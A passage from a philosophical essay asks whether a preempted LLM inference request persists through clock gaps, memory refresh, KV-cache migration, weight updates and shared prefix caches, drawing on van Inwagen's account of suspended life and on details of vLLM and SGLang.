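On the dispositional repair, a GPU that holds the weights and an undisturbed cache counts as one thing, because it is disposed to go on computing. Cells in main memory are not disposed to do so, since they will never do this computing themselves and their contents must first be copied back to the GPU. A defender could count the main memory and the GPU together, because the server as a whole is disposed to copy the cache back and continue.

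On Skowronski's proposal, the raw material in a loaded printer isn't yet a cat. For the same reason, a text waiting in a queue doesn't yet make up the request, even though the server is disposed to rebuild the discarded cache.

### Gaps between clock ticks

The strict life condition raises a problem for computations even when nobody halts them. A processor works in step with a clock, which usually ticks more than a billion times a second. At each tick, circuits take in new values, and signals run through the transistors and settle. In a simple chip, nothing else happens until the next tick. If the adding program exists only while it is adding, it seems to go out of existence each time the signals settle.

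Large chips have several clocks, so some part of them is probably always switching. But it would be odd if a program existed continuously only because its machine's clocks were out of step.

Unlike a preempted computation, a cat never stops completely in ordinary life. Its heart rests between beats and its lungs rest between breaths, but a vast number of chemical reactions overlap in its cells, so some are always under way.

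Gilmore deals with a similar worry about organisms. Nothing moves at a single instant, so we can't tell from one instant alone whether an organism is active. He therefore makes the answer depend on what happens inside the organism during any stretch of time around that instant, however brief. This works for motion, because a moving particle moves during every such stretch, but it doesn't work for a program run by a clocked processor. The gap between ticks lasts for some time, so a short enough stretch in the middle of it contains no step of the program.

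Van Inwagen's widened answer on composition contains a more useful idea, which is to ignore changes below a certain level of activity, such as the slight jitter of particles near absolute zero. We can likewise ignore pauses below a certain level. If the relevant level for the adding program is that of whole additions, the program is running as long as one addition follows another, and the gaps between ticks don't count as stops.

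This lets the running program count as running despite the gaps between its steps, but it is hard to say why it doesn't do the same for the halted one. At the level of additions, the program adds 57 and then adds 58, and a week in the queue between the two is a gap like any other. So if we ignore time altogether, a preempted program never stops, and the strict life condition no longer rules anything out.

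A defender could add that a gap counts as a stop only if it comes from outside the activity. The wait for the next tick is part of how a processor adds, as the rest between beats is part of how a heart pumps, whereas preemption is more like stopping the heart. This is probably the best reply, but preemption is also part of how computers ordinarily run programs. An operating system may interrupt a program many times a second while its user sees it running smoothly. If those interruptions are harmless, we need a reason to treat longer ones differently, and the lengths form a fairly continuous range. In Shi and colleagues' tests with ordinary recomputation, the longest pause was a quarter of a second for the typical request and 808 seconds for the worst.

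Van Inwagen could reply that this is just vagueness, which he accepts elsewhere. But a vague boundary should still separate two clearly different conditions, and a request that has waited a quarter of a second may be in exactly the same condition as one that has waited thirteen minutes. So the strict life condition seems a poor fit for computations, unless someone can explain why the length of a wait should affect whether the computation exists during it.

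### Memory that needs constant rewriting

A preempted request that stays in memory isn't entirely still, because refresh circuits keep replacing the charge that leaks from its memory cells, whether those are in the GPU or in main memory.

The activity of the refresh circuits resembles the small-scale processes in the frozen cat, which van Inwagen thought might be enough to keep its life going. In one respect the case for saying that the request continues is stronger, because the refresh circuits, unlike the cat's electrons, use energy to undo damage.

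But Skowronski's objection about frozen corpses applies here too. When a request finishes, the server marks its memory as free, but the old values may stay there, refreshed as before, until something else overwrites them. So the refreshing can't be what makes a halted request still active, since it would make a finished one active too. The refresh circuits are more like the freezer's compressor, which has to keep running for the cat to stay frozen, though nobody thinks it is part of the cat's life.

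The refreshing is also a problem for the verdict that a request kept in place is suspended. On Atkinson's definition, the simples in a suspended life keep their properties and relations "owing to the mere absence of disruptive forces". Memory cells don't meet this condition, because leakage constantly disrupts them and the circuits keep repairing them. Taken literally, the definition implies that a halted request in memory is disrupted within a fraction of a second.

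That can't be the right way to apply it, since the circuits also refresh a running program's memory, and leakage would then disrupt every program while it ran. Van Inwagen's remarks about causes suggest a better way. The refreshed charge comes directly from what remained of the old one, without using a separate record of what it should be. If that is enough, the request is suspended, but only the pattern of charges survives.

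A request on a solid-state disk needs no refreshing of this kind, because the disk keeps its contents without power. The request therefore fits van Inwagen's definition better while it is on the disk, and it is the closest thing in a computer to the cat near absolute zero. However, the server had to copy it there, which is a problem for the comparison.

### Moving the state and leaving the matter behind

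A frozen cat's particles travel with it when somebody drives it across town, but a server can move a cache without moving any particles, by setting new memory cells to the same values. Other requests overwrite the old cells. In Yildiz and colleagues' experiment, the other job ran on the GPU in the meantime, so probably little of the old physical arrangement survived there.

If matter counts, preempting a request by saving its cache to main memory is disruption. The cells in main memory were never caught up in the computation, so the saved cache is to the request roughly what Elsa is to Anna. Skowronski's proposal allows that Elsa exists, but it doesn't make her Anna. Likewise, even if the restored cache and the GPU make up a request, it need not be the old one.

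Van Inwagen later suggested that God might preserve a "naked kernel" of each person from death until resurrection, which requires less of the original matter to be kept than his earlier view did. Atkinson reports Paul Anders's reading, on which the organizational structure of the person's life becomes compacted into a small portion of the simples that took part in it. A saved cache is also a compact remnant, since it leaves out the 140 GB of weights. But the kernel consists of original simples and the copy in main memory contains none, so the suggestion still doesn't cover the preempted computation.

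There is good reason to think that organization counts, in which case moving the cache is harmless. Running programs constantly move their values between memory and the processor. The adding program's total might be in a register at one moment and in main memory at the next, and nobody thinks this ends the run. The defender of matter could reply that a running program moves these values itself, as a cat replaces its own matter by eating, whereas a scheduler moves the cache of a halted request. Replacing every atom of a frozen cat would be much more worrying than letting the cat eat.

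The old cells are linked fairly directly to the new ones, however. The copying is much like what the refresh circuits do, except that the charge goes into a different cell. It doesn't pass through anybody's mind, as van Inwagen thinks God's reassembly of a man would, and the hardware needs no description of what the values mean. Someone who accepts that a request can continue through refreshing should probably accept that it can continue through moving as well.

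Organization can also change while the request stays where it is. The freezing mode in vLLM exists mainly for training, when an operator pauses the requests, loads updated weights and resumes. According to vLLM, a request can then contain tokens from the old weights followed by tokens from the new, and vLLM can label which are which. If the operator keeps the cache, the new weights continue from numbers that the old ones produced. A small update is a bit like slight surgery on the frozen cat's brain, which the cat could presumably survive. Loading an unrelated model would not be like this, even if that model could use the cache.

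We can't tell whether a request has survived a halt by checking whether it writes what it would have written without one. Shi and colleagues ran the same requests under recomputation and under their own system, which moves the cache, with the model always choosing the most probable next token. Only 4 of 1,197 answers were identical. They attribute such differences to changes in which requests the GPU was processing together, and those changes can alter an answer without any preemption. The same request could have produced a different answer in different circumstances, so a changed answer doesn't show that the original request has ended.

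### One saved state, two requests

If organization counts, a saved state can continue in two places at once, and serving systems use this to avoid repeating work. According to Ozeri and colleagues, vLLM can store pieces of a cache under names that depend on their tokens, so identical stretches of text share one saved copy. When thousands of conversations begin with the same long instructions, the server can compute the cache for those instructions once and reuse it for all of them.

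SGLang is another serving program, and its article *Kimi K3* describes a harder case. For each request, the model Kimi K3 keeps a growing cache and a fixed-size block of numbers that it overwrites at every token. The block takes up about 54 MB on each of eight GPUs. Two requests might both begin with the text ABC, with one continuing with D and the other with E. If they shared one block, the first request would change it to the state after ABCD, and the second could no longer start from ABC. So SGLang keeps the saved block unchanged and gives each request its own copy to overwrite.

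Suppose a request halted after ABC and two requests continue from its saved state. They can't both be the halted request, because then they would be the same request, and they are writing different answers. Atkinson describes how Anders uses this argument, called the duplication objection, against accounts of resurrection that would allow one life to continue in two bodies.

By the standard of matter, if one of the two continues in the original cells, it is the old request and the other is a copy. But SGLang gives both of them copies, so by this standard neither is the old request. By the standard of organization, both have an equal claim, as with the adding program on two machines. Whether the first request survives may again depend on whether anybody starts the second, which the user of the first would usually have no way of knowing.

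Shared storage makes the organization view even harder to apply. Suppose your request stops and the server discards the request's cache, but still has one that it saved for a stranger who sent exactly the same text. When your request resumes, it may load the stranger's cache and continue correctly, because the numbers are the ones it needs. But if organization were all that mattered, the saved state would belong to both requests equally. To tell them apart, we need something else, such as the server's record of who is waiting for which answer. That record is a convention, like the identification number that distinguishes a forked program from its copy.

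Perhaps a saved state is more like a piece of music than a stopped request. Two orchestras can play the same piece at the same time without being one orchestra. If an orchestra breaks off at bar 57 and two others play on from there, the music continues, but neither later performance need be the same performance as the first. On this view, a request that continues from a copy is a new run that starts from the old run's numbers.

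This suits the cache for a shared set of instructions, which never really belonged to one request. It suits Yildiz and colleagues' job less well, because they saved one cache, restored it once, and let the same job write the rest of its 7,000 tokens. It is hard to believe that the job ended when they copied out its cache just because they could have restored that cache twice.
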